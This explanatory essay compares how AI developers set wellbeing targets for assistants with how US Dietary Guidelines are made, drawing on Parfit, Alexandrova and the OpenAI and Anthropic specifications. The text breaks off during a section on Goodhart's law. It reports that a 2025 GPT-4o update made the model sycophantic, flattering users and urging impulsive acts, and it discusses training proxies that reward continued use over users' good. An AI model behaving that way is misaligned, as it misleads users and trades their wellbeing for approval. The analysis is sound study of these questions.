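# Who sets the wellbeing target for AI assistants, and what disputes over dietary guidelines show

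## What a wellbeing target is and how dietary guidelines are made

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a language model that a company has trained to answer questions and carry out requests in conversation. People use assistants for office work and programming, and also for help with relationships, habits and hard decisions, where the answer someone wants to hear is often not the one that would do them good. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who keeps asking for reassurance about another person's ambiguous romantic signals. The comforting reply, that the other person is probably just busy, may well be true on any one evening. But hearing it every evening for several weeks can lead the user to put off considering honestly whether the interest is mutual.

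A company that wants its assistant to serve this user over those weeks has to decide what serving them means. Its answer is a *wellbeing target*, the account of what is good for users, explicit or implied, that the company trains and tests its assistant to promote. Governments face much the same task with food. Since 1980 the US government has issued the *Dietary Guidelines for Americans*, official advice on what to eat to stay healthy. It has had to choose which outcomes matter, decide how much evidence is enough, and publicly change its advice, notably on fat, while industries with money at stake watched. That history makes the guidelines a useful but imperfect comparison for the question of who should set a wellbeing target for AI.

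### How an assistant gets its aims

An assistant's aims come from training, not line-by-line programming. Training starts with a base model, which has learned from a very large body of writing to continue text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next two steps. The company first trains the model on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the company scores them, and an update makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely.

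Many of the scores come from people's preferences, an approach called *preference training*. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare candidate responses and mark the one they prefer. Preference training works well when a person can judge success immediately, for instance whether an explanation was clear or code worked. But the rater judges a single response, or at most a single session. Nobody goes back a month later to mark down the reassurance about the romance, so training doesn't penalize it. Anderson and colleagues treat this as a problem of credit assignment. The outcomes that matter arrive late and companies seldom observe them, so training relies on ratings, which are immediate and plentiful.

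OpenAI combines users' preferences with other reward signals, which reflect whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and consistent with its written policies. The weight on each signal shapes how the finished model behaves. Somebody therefore has to decide how much users' preferences should count when the correct answer is unwelcome, and that decision is a judgment about what is good for users.

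The written policies form a *model specification*, a developer's public statement of how its assistant should behave. OpenAI has had one, the Model Spec, since 2024. The Model Spec contains a small set of hard rules that no user can override and a larger set of defaults that users and outside developers can change, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Any employee may propose a change, and a group of staff from across the company approves the final text. The document also commits the company to optimising responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them.

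Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has written more about wellbeing itself. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask the model to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. They accept reliance on the assistant if the person would endorse it on reflection, as when someone wants a piece of code but has no wish to learn to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that other sources of support matter too. Claude should be "engaging" only in the way a trusted friend is. This is a wellbeing target in plain prose, and it leaves a great deal to judgment. It also includes the hope that people will leave a conversation feeling better off, which is rather close to the momentary satisfaction that the same passage warns against. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes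 New Claude AI Constitution*, reported that Anthropic uses the text directly in training, to produce synthetic data and to rank responses.

A specification describes how a company intends its models to behave, and both companies admit that their models fall short. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to run up to three months ahead of its current models, and it acknowledges that training can teach behaviour that conflicts with the text.

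Commercial measures are a further influence. Before fully launching a model, OpenAI runs A/B tests in which it gives the model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between responses and their patterns of use. Companies also care about retention, meaning how many users keep coming back, and some charge by usage. Anderson and colleagues point out that such measures reward continued interaction even when less would be better. A user who gets one frank answer about the romance and then asks the other person directly will show up in the figures as a drop in use.

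Even without the specification, there would still be a target. Anderson and colleagues list what the usual training objective settles by default. Success is whatever the user endorses at the end of the turn. The interests that count are those of the current user, and effects on other people are mostly left out. The assistant's role is to comply unless a safety rule applies. Each of these defaults answers a question about wellbeing, and the answers are odd. Few people, for example, would call a friend's advice good merely because it was pleasant to hear. The paper proposes a modest change. Preference training would remain the norm for tasks such as coding and summarising, but companies would also train and test at least one mode for long-term wellbeing, which users could choose for themselves.

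The target a company writes down can differ greatly from the one that shapes its model in practice. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more *sycophantic*. Anthropic defines sycophancy as telling users what they want to hear instead of what is true and helpful. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, although OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged this. The update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. No test before launch looked for sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but A/B tests indicated that users liked it, and OpenAI sided with the users, which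 it later called the wrong decision. This diagnosis is OpenAI's own early account and blames several changes, so the thumbs-up signal was probably only one cause. Still, user approval prevailed both in the training signals and in the decision to launch. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that about 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time and conceded that a single default cannot capture every preference.

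### How the Dietary Guidelines are made

A section of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Agriculture and the Secretary of Health and Human Services to publish the Dietary Guidelines at least every five years. The Guidelines must be based on "the preponderance of the scientific and medical knowledge" current at the time, a phrase the section does not define. Every federal agency must promote the Guidelines in any food, nutrition or health programme it runs. An agency that wants to issue its own dietary advice to the general population must first send the text to the two Secretaries, who have sixty days to check that it agrees with the Guidelines or is based on new knowledge they accept as valid.

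The section does not mention an expert committee. *The Dietary Guidelines for Americans* (Barry, 2023), a report for Congress, describes the early dispute that led to one. In 1977 a Senate committee published numerical goals for the national diet, and industry groups and some scientists questioned whether the evidence supported them. The departments had their own scientists review the evidence and issued the first Dietary Guidelines in 1980. Complaints continued, and a Senate report directed the government to bring in outsiders. A committee of nine nutrition scientists reviewed the first edition in 1983, and an *advisory committee* has preceded every edition since.

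The work now begins with a list of questions. For the 2025–2030 edition, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) spent a year drafting the list and opened it to public comment in spring 2022, according to HHS and USDA's *Learn About the Process*. They received about 1,400 comments. The departments favoured questions that were relevant to food-based advice, important to public health, useful to federal programmes, not already covered elsewhere and backed by enough research to review. They sent alcohol and environmental sustainability to separate processes. For editions before 2020–2025, the departments appointed the committee first, and its members then chose the questions with some input from officials. The departments said the change made the process more transparent and helped them match members' expertise to the topics, but it also gave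 officials more say over what the scientists would review.

Next, the departments appoint the committee. Anyone may nominate a candidate. Staff look for at least ten years of relevant experience, ethics officials check each person's finances for conflicts of interest, and the two Secretaries jointly appoint the members. The last two committees each had 20 unpaid members. Over about two years, the members analyse data and carry out systematic reviews, which gather and assess the studies on a question under a protocol fixed in advance. They also use food pattern modelling to calculate whether a given mix of foods can supply what the body needs within a calorie limit.

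The 2020 committee's work on added sugar is an example of this modelling. The committee found that meeting all food group and nutrient needs with nutrient-dense foods takes 85% of a day's calories, which leaves 15% for solid fats and added sugars together. If people divide that 15% in the proportions they eat now, added sugars get 6% of the day's calories. The committee therefore recommended lowering the limit from 10% of calories to 6%.

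The departments kept it at 10%, saying that the preponderance of evidence did not support the change. They could do this because federal law allows such committees only to advise. Staff at HHS and USDA write the Dietary Guidelines, drawing on the committee's scientific report, which is explicitly not a draft, and on comments from the public and other agencies. Federal scientists and outside reviewers check the text, and both Secretaries must approve it. Congress influences the guidelines only indirectly, through the budget and its confirmation of the Secretaries, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Dietary Guidelines for Americans (DGA)* (2025) notes. The administration set the committee's report aside for the latest edition, published on 7 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Publishes Updated 2025-2030 Dietary Guidelines for Americans* (2026).

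The Dietary Guidelines have most of their effect through the programmes that follow them. A separate law requires federally funded school meals to reflect the latest edition. SNEB's *Congress Sign on Letter re DGA Process* (2026), a letter from a society of nutrition educators, also lists food aid for low-income households, the WIC programme for mothers and young children, Head Start preschools and Meals on Wheels for older people. These programmes take time to change. The California Department of Education's *Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2025-2030* told schools that the new edition did not immediately alter their operations, since USDA first had to write a rule. USDA proposed school standards in February 2023, partly to match the previous edition (2020–2025), and made them final in April 2024; the first compulsory menu changes came in July 2025, during that edition's last year, as Mills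 (2026) reported.

USDA proposed the next set of standards on 2 December 2026. They would require protein at every school breakfast and lunch and tighten the limits on added sugar. The federal child nutrition programmes serve more than nine billion meals a year, and USDA's central estimate of the extra cost is $7.9 billion over five years, with a range of $4.8 billion to $13 billion (James, 2026, *RFK Jr.’s school lunch overhaul could leave families facing higher costs*). The public can comment before the rule becomes final.

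### The two processes side by side

| | Dietary Guidelines | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome wanted | Less disease, longer life | Users' long-term wellbeing |
| Proxy | Blood cholesterol, body weight | Raters' choices, thumbs-up, continued use |
| Evidence | Systematic reviews, food pattern modelling, data analysis | Rater comparisons, in-house tests, A/B tests |
| Experts | Outside advisory committee | Mostly the company's own staff and testers |
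| Final decision | Two Secretaries | The company |
| Revision | At least every five years | Whenever the company chooses |

The comparison is weakest on outcomes. The 2020 committee studied how dietary patterns affect eight outcomes, including heart disease, type 2 diabetes, some cancers and death from any cause. Nutrition scientists often cannot wait for heart attacks and deaths, so they rely on a *surrogate endpoint* such as blood cholesterol, but a later study that counts heart attacks can show that the surrogate was misleading. Wellbeing has no agreed outcome that could be used to check a surrogate in this way. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether it consists in pleasure, getting what one wants, or something more like a life of good character and achievement. Anderson and colleagues decline to commit to any one doctrine and suggest measuring such things as regret, clarity and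 progress towards goals. If a year with an assistant leaves someone with fewer regrets but also fewer friends, no further measurement will settle whether it did them good. Almost everyone agrees about extreme cases, and Anthropic tests how Claude handles conversations about suicide and self-harm, but those tests give little help in choosing between two replies about an unanswered text message.

The Dietary Guidelines are also public advice that people can ignore, and most do. The 2025 committee found that few Americans eat as the guidelines recommend, and Barry reports no noticeable improvement in the nation's diet since 1980. In *The MAHA Dietary Guidelines II*, the nutrition scholar Marion Nestle (2026) objects that the newest edition leaves individuals to eat well on their own against an entire food system. An assistant's target, by contrast, shapes the wording of each reply in private,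 and the user never sees the reply that another target would have produced. Users can change some defaults, but only if they know those defaults exist. The nearest dietary parallel is the school cafeteria, where rules determine what a child is served, though even there a parent can look up the rules.

The two also differ in speed. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year and began withdrawing the sycophantic one within days of its release, whereas a change in the Dietary Guidelines takes years to affect school lunches. A company can therefore undo a mistake far faster than a government can, at least when the mistake is as obvious as that one, but it can introduce a new one just as quickly. Frequent updates also make slow harms hard to study, because researchers who wanted to know how a year of a model's advice affects people would need the model to stay the same for a year.

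## Which definition of wellbeing to aim at

Even if a company kept one model unchanged for a year and followed the people who used it, its researchers would still have to say what a good year for those people is. Philosophers usually start from Derek Parfit's classification of theories of wellbeing in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984), an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*. On *hedonistic* theories, the best life for someone is the happiest one. On *desire-fulfilment* theories, it is the life that best fulfils the person's desires. On *objective list* theories, some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them.

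### Pleasure, desires and a list of goods

A hedonist has to explain what pleasure is, even though hedonism looks like the simplest of these theories. Quenching a thirst, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy share no single feeling. Parfit argues that they count as pleasures because the person wants each experience while having it. A hedonist can therefore rank experiences by how much the person prefers them. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. On this version of hedonism, thinking in torment was the better state for him.

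The problem with every version of hedonism is that it counts only states of mind. Suppose someone badly wants not to be deceived, but their friends deceive them so well that they never find out. Their experience is the same as if the friends had been honest, so a hedonist must conclude that they have lost nothing. Robert Nozick made the same point in 1974 with an imaginary machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Most people say they would not plug in for life. The objection has practical importance for AI assistants, because hedonism would count flattery as a pure benefit if the user enjoyed it and never saw through it.

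Desire theories avoid this result because a desire is fulfilled only if the world really is as the person wants. But they can easily count too much as part of a person's wellbeing. Parfit imagines meeting a sick stranger, strongly wanting the stranger to recover, and never hearing of them again. If the stranger recovers, it is odd to say that Parfit's life has gone better. So he considers a narrower version, the Success Theory, which counts only desires about one's own life. On this theory, an exiled parent who wanted above all to raise their children well has a worse life if the children fail through the parent's mistakes, even if the parent never finds out.

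A desire theorist must also decide how to add up desires. One method gives each desire a number for its strength, adds the numbers for fulfilled desires and subtracts those for unfulfilled ones. Parfit's counterexample is a drug that gives no pleasure but makes people wake each morning with an intense desire for another dose, which they can always get. Each dose raises the sum, so by this method making someone an addict would benefit them, even though they would rather not be addicted and would always regret it. Parfit therefore prefers to count only *global* desires, which are about one's whole life or a part of it considered as a whole.

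Even global desires can be misguided. In an example Parfit takes from John Rawls, a man wants to spend his life counting blades of grass, though he knows he could do important work in applied mathematics. On the Success Theory, counting could be best for him. A defender might answer that no real person is like that. Parfit thinks this answer is inadequate, because anyone who admits that the man would be choosing badly has already given up the theory.

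Objective list theorists can say that the grass-counter is missing something. Parfit's sample list of goods includes knowledge, rational activity, developing one's abilities, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty, and his list of bad things includes being manipulated, deceived or deprived of liberty. A desire theorist thinks deception is bad for people because they don't want it, whereas a list theorist thinks they don't want it because it is bad. The standard objection is that someone could have everything on the list, enjoy none of it and have no wish for it to continue, and it is hard to see how the list would have done them any good. Such a theory is also difficult to apply, because a company can ask users what they enjoy or want, but it would have to defend a list on the merits.

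Parfit ends with a composite view rather than choosing one of the three. On this view, what is good for someone is to have things such as knowledge and love while strongly wanting them, and neither having them nor wanting them is worth much alone.

### Three replies to the same question

The choice of definition greatly affects how an assistant should answer the user from the previous section, who seeks reassurance every evening about an uncertain romance. Suppose the user pastes in the day's messages and asks why the other person might have been slow to answer. The assistant could offer comfort by saying the other person is surely just busy. It could answer only the question asked, listing the likely reasons, including fading interest. Or it could point out that the messages can't settle the matter, mention how often the question has come up, and urge the user to talk it over frankly with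 a friend who knows them both.

| What counts | Likely order, best first | What could change the order |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure this evening | Comforting, literal, friend | The user no longer believes the comfort |
| Pleasure over the year | Friend, literal, comforting | The romance works out by itself |
| All desires, added up | Comforting, literal, friend | The nightly wish is weak |
| Desires about life as a whole | Friend, literal, comforting | The user would sooner not know |
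| A list with knowledge and friendship on it | Friend, literal, comforting | The friend gives bad advice |

The third row works like Parfit's drug example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the wish for comfort has a strength of 3 on each of sixty evenings, and that the wish to know where one stands and get on with life has a strength of 50. The sum for comfort every night is 60 × 3 − 50 = 130. If the third reply disappoints the user for seven evenings and then leads to a talk that settles things, the sum is 50 − 7 × 3 = 29. On the global version, only the 50 counts, so the order reverses. A company that trained its assistant on the sum would gain by making the nightly wish come back, which is uncomfortably close to what the commercial measures in the previous section already reward.

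In this example, the time span and the method of adding matter more than the choice among Parfit's three kinds of theory. Once a company looks at the whole year, and at desires about life as a whole, the theories mostly give the same answer. They give different answers for another user who suspects that the interest is one-sided, enjoys hoping anyway, and has decided on reflection to keep hoping for a while. Under hedonism and the desire theories, the assistant should probably play along, though perhaps without saying anything false, but under an objective list that includes knowledge, the friend may still come first.

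Measuring regret, as Anderson and colleagues suggest, is of limited help. Parfit describes choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*, and says he would regret neither. If a lack of regret proved that an option was better, each evening would have been better than the other. So a user who has no regrets after a year of comforting replies may still have missed something they would have valued far more. Finding out would require comparing how strongly they would endorse that year and the alternative, but they can live through only one.

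### Why the data cannot choose the definition

Research on wellbeing can't settle alone which definition to aim at. *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, by the philosopher Anna Alexandrova, explains why. Many findings in the field are what she calls *mixed claims*, which are empirical hypotheses about a cause or a correlation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgment. "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being" is an example. Researchers can check the commutes and the statistics, but they also need a definition of wellbeing. Psychologists variously define it as a favourable balance of positive over negative emotions, a person's satisfaction with their life, or good functioning with a sense of achievement and meaning. Choosing one of these requires a view about what is good for people.

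The choice of definition also limits what a study can find. Alexandrova notes that a researcher who relies on life-satisfaction questionnaires can never find that someone who complains constantly is doing well. A researcher who measures only emotions can't find that a tortured artist is doing well, even if the artist warmly endorses their life. A claim that an assistant improves users' wellbeing likewise depends on both the data and the chosen definition of wellbeing.

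Alexandrova thinks scientists can't avoid a value judgment by reporting only what follows if wellbeing is life satisfaction, or if it is a balance of emotions, because someone still has to choose which definitions to consider. She traces this conditional approach to the philosopher Ernest Nagel. Ordinary usage won't settle the choice, since people disagree about wellbeing even within one community. Nor can researchers test every definition on record, which would have to include knowledge of God and various meditative states. Leaving the choice to philosophers or voters works little better, because value judgments recur throughout a study, even in deciding what counts as healthy parental involvement. It would also ignore what scientists have learned about values from facts. For example, developmental psychologists came to regard attachment as crucial to children's wellbeing because they knew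 how institutions affected orphans.

*Reformed division of labor for the science of wellbeing* describes a continuing dispute in the field over where to start. Some want to begin with philosophers' theories, others want to begin with direct measures and study what drives them, and Alexandrova's camp works from both theory and measurement. Starting with measures is easier, but calling a measure "direct" assumes that it measures the right thing.

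Alexandrova names two dangers. *Imposition* is building a view of wellbeing into a science when the people studied have good reason to reject it. *Inattention* is making the value judgment without noticing it, as when a British Treasury economist told a civil servant that evaluation just means cost-benefit analysis. A developer who assumes a good reply just means one that gets a thumbs-up makes the same mistake. Alexandrova recommends stating the value judgment openly, then checking whether the finding holds on every serious definition of wellbeing, and consulting the people affected if it doesn't.

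The second remedy takes little effort when it works, as it largely did in the romance example, but it doesn't always work. Alexandrova cites a 2010 study in which Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found that a high income improved people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional wellbeing, so the value of economic growth seemed to depend on the measure. In 2023 Kahneman revised this with Matthew Killingsworth and Barbara Mellers, finding that happiness keeps rising with income for most people and levels off mainly among the unhappiest. The two measures were closer than they had seemed, which is some encouragement for the method. But it took thirteen years and better data to find this out, and a company that updates its model every few months will seldom wait that long.

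### How the aim of dietary advice moved

"Healthy diet" is a mixed term too, and its meaning has changed along with the problems that officials wanted food to solve. In the 1890s the chemist Wilbur Atwater, writing for USDA, compared foods by how much protein and energy a working family's money would buy. On that measure fruit and leafy vegetables were poor value. After chemists identified vitamins early in the twentieth century, official advice turned to preventing deficiency. In its wartime food guide of 1943, the Basic Seven, USDA gave butter and fortified margarine their own group, largely for their vitamin A. By 1980 officials were more worried about chronic disease, above all heart disease, and in the first Dietary Guidelines they advised Americans to avoid too much fat, saturated fat and cholesterol, which meant limiting butter.

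New research on fat explains part of that reversal, but butter still contained vitamin A and Atwater's sums were still correct. Officials were now asking a different question because deficiency had become rare, food had become cheaper, and heart disease had become the leading cause of death. These facts were much of the reason the aim changed, which fits Alexandrova's view that people learn about values partly from facts. But they could change the aim only because almost everyone already agreed that early death is bad.

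No such agreement was available in 2015. That year's advisory committee reported that a diet with more plant foods and fewer animal foods was both healthier and less damaging to the environment than the usual American diet. It wanted the guidelines to take sustainability into account, partly because future Americans will also need to eat. In October the two Secretaries, Tom Vilsack and Sylvia Burwell, announced that the guidelines were not the right place to discuss sustainability and would keep to nutritional and dietary information. In December Congress wrote the same limit into a spending law. The Secretaries may have read their legal mandate correctly, but they still made a choice about whose wellbeing counts, which more evidence on cattle and emissions would not have settled.

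A company faces that choice whenever a conversation affects someone who isn't in it. The other person in the romance has an interest in what the assistant says, and so does the friend, who may have to hear about it.

### What developers and researchers say they aim at

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 does not commit the company to any of the three theories. Askell and colleagues list five things for Claude to consider in a request: what the person wants right now, the goals behind it, the unstated standards a reply should meet, the person's right to make their own decisions, and their wellbeing. They worry that Claude might impose its own idea of the good life, so they point it to what people have long understood about being a positive presence in someone's life. People tend to see flattery, manipulation, isolation and enabling unhealthy patterns as corrosive, and paternalism and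 moralising as disrespectful. They see honesty, encouraging genuine connection and supporting someone's growth as signs of real care.

In substance this is an objective list, though its authority comes from common agreement rather than a theory of value. Other parts of the text draw on the rival theories. The test of whether users would endorse their reliance on reflection is close to Parfit's global desires, and the hope that people leave feeling better off is hedonist. The mixture is sensible where the theories agree. In the romance example, comforting the user every night would enable an unhealthy pattern, and urging them every night to have the talk would be moralising, so Claude has to find something in between. Common wisdom does not settle how many evenings Claude should wait before mentioning the friend. It also varies between families, and in some a blunt lecture about a suitor is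 a normal way to show care.

OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values in situations their instructions don't address. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation, and OpenAI describes it as understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of everyone affected and following relevant social and professional norms. A new subsection covers how past conversations and stored memories should inform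 the model's view of what a person wants.

Wellbeing is not one of the five, and the foundation is closest to a desire theory, with other people's interests added under care. The previous edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), included the aim of maximising users' autonomy as far as was safe and feasible. Agency in the new sense requires a little more of the model. A user left uninterrupted for sixty evenings has plenty of autonomy but may be no better able to choose, and a model that remembers those evenings now has a reason to mention them. It is doubtful that much will change in practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give a model little help with hard cases. OpenAI said that its current models do not yet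 fully reflect the new text and that it is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters.

The two companies also differ over whether a model should hold such aims at all. Askell and colleagues want Claude's helpfulness to come from real care for people's overall flourishing. Before the October rewrite, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* treated benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, which its models should not pursue autonomously. The models were to follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users, even when some people would dislike the result. The new edition keeps an updated chain of command. Anthropic's approach risks a model that acts confidently on a mistaken idea of someone's good, while OpenAI's risks one that helps a user carry out a plan they will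 regret.

Some researchers want to go further than either company. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue that work on AI safety has concentrated on preventing harm, much as psychology once concentrated on illness. A model can pass every safety test and still not help anyone live well. They define *positive alignment* as developing AI systems that remain safe and cooperative while actively supporting "human and ecological flourishing". This support should be pluralistic, polycentric, context-sensitive and user-authored. Pluralistic means allowing for many ideas of a good life. Polycentric means having many legitimate centres of oversight, with no single one in charge. User-authored means that people and communities decide for themselves what the system should help them pursue.

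Laukkonen and colleagues base their account of flourishing on research that counts physical and mental health, life satisfaction, a sense of purpose, a virtuous character and close relationships. This is a broad objective list with life satisfaction as one item, and the word "ecological" adds environmental sustainability, which the Secretaries left out of the dietary guidelines in 2015. But they also require that users write their own target, which makes the user's desires decisive. If a user deliberately writes a target that leaves out relationships, this requirement conflicts with the list. Laukkonen and colleagues would mostly let the user decide, and they accept that some people will want a system that just follows instructions. They also reject the idea that all preferences are equally good, and it is not obvious how a system could act on that view while leaving the target to its user.

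### Whether flourishing can be optimised from outside

An older and more basic objection to all of these aims is that, if directing one's own life is part of flourishing, a system that made every right choice for someone would remove part of what it was meant to produce. Cosmos Institute's *The Model and the Tree* describes such a person as a patient of the optimisation rather than its architect. The essay, from an organisation that supports people building AI for human flourishing, takes its title from *On Liberty*, in which John Stuart Mill compared human nature to a tree that has to grow by its own inward forces and contrasted it with a machine built to a model. Aristotle likewise held that people become virtuous by practising virtue, which nobody can do on their behalf.

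The objection fits most naturally with a list theory that includes self-direction. A hedonist need not accept it, since a well-managed life might be very pleasant. A desire theorist will accept it only for people who want to run their own lives, but most people do.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed machines that start out uncertain about human values and learn about them mainly from people's behaviour. Cosmos Institute likes the uncertainty but sees two problems with relying on behaviour. Earlier systems have already shaped much of it, so a machine may learn wants that people never really endorsed. Behaviour also shows who people have been, while what matters for growth is who they are trying to become. A user who has asked for reassurance on sixty evenings will probably ask again tomorrow, but that is poor evidence that they want to be someone who keeps asking.

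The more promising reply is to let users set the target. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish *consented guidance*, in which people authorise a system to align their immediate actions with their higher-order goals, from *technocratic imposition*, in which somebody else sets those goals. On a calm Sunday, a user might tell the assistant to speak up whenever they keep returning to the same thoughts. When it suggests the friend on Tuesday night, it is doing what they asked. Without the Sunday instruction, the same suggestion would be a mild imposition.

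This reply answers much of the objection, but not all of it. Cosmos Institute points out that a system must still decide how to act on the preferences people give it. Someone who asks for more serious films may get nothing but arthouse cinema and be no closer to the person they hoped to become. The user may also have changed their mind for good reasons between the Sunday instruction and the Tuesday request, and neither automatically overrides the other. Parfit's global desires favour the Sunday instruction, at least if the user still endorses the plan when they look back on it.

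The remaining part of the objection is more about how an assistant helps than whether it may. The essay contrasts a map, which extends a traveller's judgment, with a chatbot that replaces that judgment by making the decisions. Cosmos Institute wants assistants that make their influence visible, show people options they haven't considered, ask before changing anything that bears on their deeper commitments, and are easy to leave. A developer could build all of that without a finished theory of the good life. But the user has to take part, and many never open the settings. For them, the target is still the default that someone at the company has to write.

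## Turning wellbeing into a score for training

Whoever writes that default must also turn it into numbers, because reinforcement learning needs a score for each response, or at least a judgment of which of two responses is better. A paragraph about friendship and honesty doesn't provide either, so the developer chooses a scale for each part of wellbeing and a weight for each scale. The developer then picks a proxy, something measurable during training that should rise and fall with wellbeing, and training changes the model in whatever way raises that proxy. Even a developer who starts with a good definition can depart from it at any of these steps.

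### What the questionnaires ask

Psychologists mostly measure wellbeing by asking people about it. Anderson and colleagues suggest two established questionnaires for studies of AI assistants: the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which Ed Diener and three colleagues published in 1985, and the PERMA Profiler, which Julie Butler and Margaret Kern published in 2016.

On the Satisfaction with Life Scale, people rate their agreement with five statements from 1 to 7, for a total between 5 and 35. The statements are that their life is close to their ideal, that its conditions are excellent, that they are satisfied with it, that they have so far got the important things they want, and that they would change almost nothing if they could live it again. The scale doesn't mention health, friends or money, so respondents decide for themselves what matters and how much. This puts it close to Parfit's desires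 about life as a whole. The last statement is about regret, and someone may agree with it only because they never saw the alternative.

PERMA stands for positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment, the five elements of flourishing in the psychologist Martin Seligman's account. The Profiler has 23 questions, each answered from 0 to 10, and fifteen of them cover these elements, three for each. People say, for example, how often they feel joyful, how often they become absorbed in what they're doing, and how far they get help and support when they need it. The other eight questions cover health, negative emotions, loneliness and overall happiness. The overall score is the average of the fifteen PERMA answers and the one on happiness, so loneliness doesn't count towards it directly. This is an objective list with equal weights, and Butler and Kern chose both the list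 and the weights.

Both questionnaires cover a person's whole life. One reply about an unanswered text message won't detectably change either total, and two of Diener's five statements are largely about the past. Anderson and colleagues therefore propose using the questionnaires to compare groups of people in a study, alongside measures specific to the decision at hand. To score a single reply, a developer needs a more direct measure, such as a judge's scores on several domains of wellbeing.

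### Combining the marks

Suppose a judge scores two replies to the romance user from 0 to 10 on emotional relief and on relationships. Reply A, the comforting one, gets 8 for relief and 3 for relationships. Reply B gets 5 for each. A wins on the arithmetic mean, 5.5 to 5, but B wins on the geometric mean (the square root of the two scores' product), 5 to 4.9. The choice of mean would therefore determine which reply the model learns to prefer.

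The arithmetic mean counts every point equally, so enough relief can make up for any damage to relationships. With the geometric mean, equal percentage changes count equally. Raising A's relationships mark from 3 to 4 would then count as much as raising its relief mark from 8 to about 10.7, which is off the scale, and a zero in either domain would make the total zero. A stricter developer could use only the lowest mark, in which case B wins by 5 to 3. The result can also depend on the weights, since A wins on a weighted arithmetic mean only if relief gets more than 40% of the weight. Facts about the two replies can't show which rule is right, because each rule is a view about how far one good can make up for the lack of another.

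The geometric mean can also change which reply wins depending on where the scale starts. If the judge numbers the same scale from 1 to 11 instead of 0 to 10, A's marks become 9 and 4, B's become 6 and 6, and the replies tie at 6. If the scale runs from 2 to 12, A wins. The arithmetic mean avoids this problem because adding a point to every mark doesn't change the order. Nobody knows where the true zero of a relationship lies, so an arbitrary choice of numbering could decide which reply the model learns to give.

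Nutritionists have used a similar rule for years. USDA's Healthy Eating Index measures how closely a diet follows the Dietary Guidelines by adding up points for thirteen components, to a maximum of 100. Someone can lose all ten points for sodium and still score 90. The total is acceptable for describing a nation's diet, but it would be poor guidance for a person with high blood pressure.

Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, object to this kind of compensation, in which gains in one domain conceal a serious loss in another. Their framework for judging AI systems by their effect on human flourishing includes safeguards against unacceptable losses in any one dimension or group of people. They acknowledge that they have not calibrated its weights empirically, and they do not think it is ready to be used on its own as a reward function. Surveys of how people trade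 peace of mind against friendship could help calibrate the weights, but a developer would still have to decide whether the average person's trade-off should govern a reply to someone who would make a different one.

A large recent comparison of models shows the effect of weights. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) assembled 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks, some for helpful behaviour and some for harmful behaviour. They ran ten models through 48,540 six-turn conversations with simulated users, and another language model judged the results. The models showed helpful behaviour in 68.7% of cases and avoided harmful behaviour in 53.1%.

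GPT-5.6 Luna came second at avoiding harm and Claude Sonnet 5 came fourth when every conversation counted equally, but they swapped places when every benchmark counted equally. They swapped because two of the benchmarks supply 183 of the 349 metrics on harm, so counting conversations equally gives those two more than half the weight. The weights decide the order of models that are close together, but GPT-5.6 Terra came first and DeepSeek V4 Flash last either way.

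Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that such judgments will almost always depend on which capabilities people value most. They publish separate results for each area in what they call an "AI nutrition label", so readers can weigh the results themselves, as shoppers do with sugar and salt. A developer who wants to train on the results can't leave the weighing to readers, because training requires a rule for which of two replies to prefer, and somebody has to choose that rule before the user arrives.

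### When the proxy rises and wellbeing falls

A proxy that is good enough for comparing today's replies may fail once training has changed the replies. People often call this Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Simple arithmetic shows how it can happen. Let P be the proxy score, such as how warmly users rate a reply, and suppose that wellbeing is W = P − 0.25P².

| Proxy score P | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
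|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing W | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | −1.25 |

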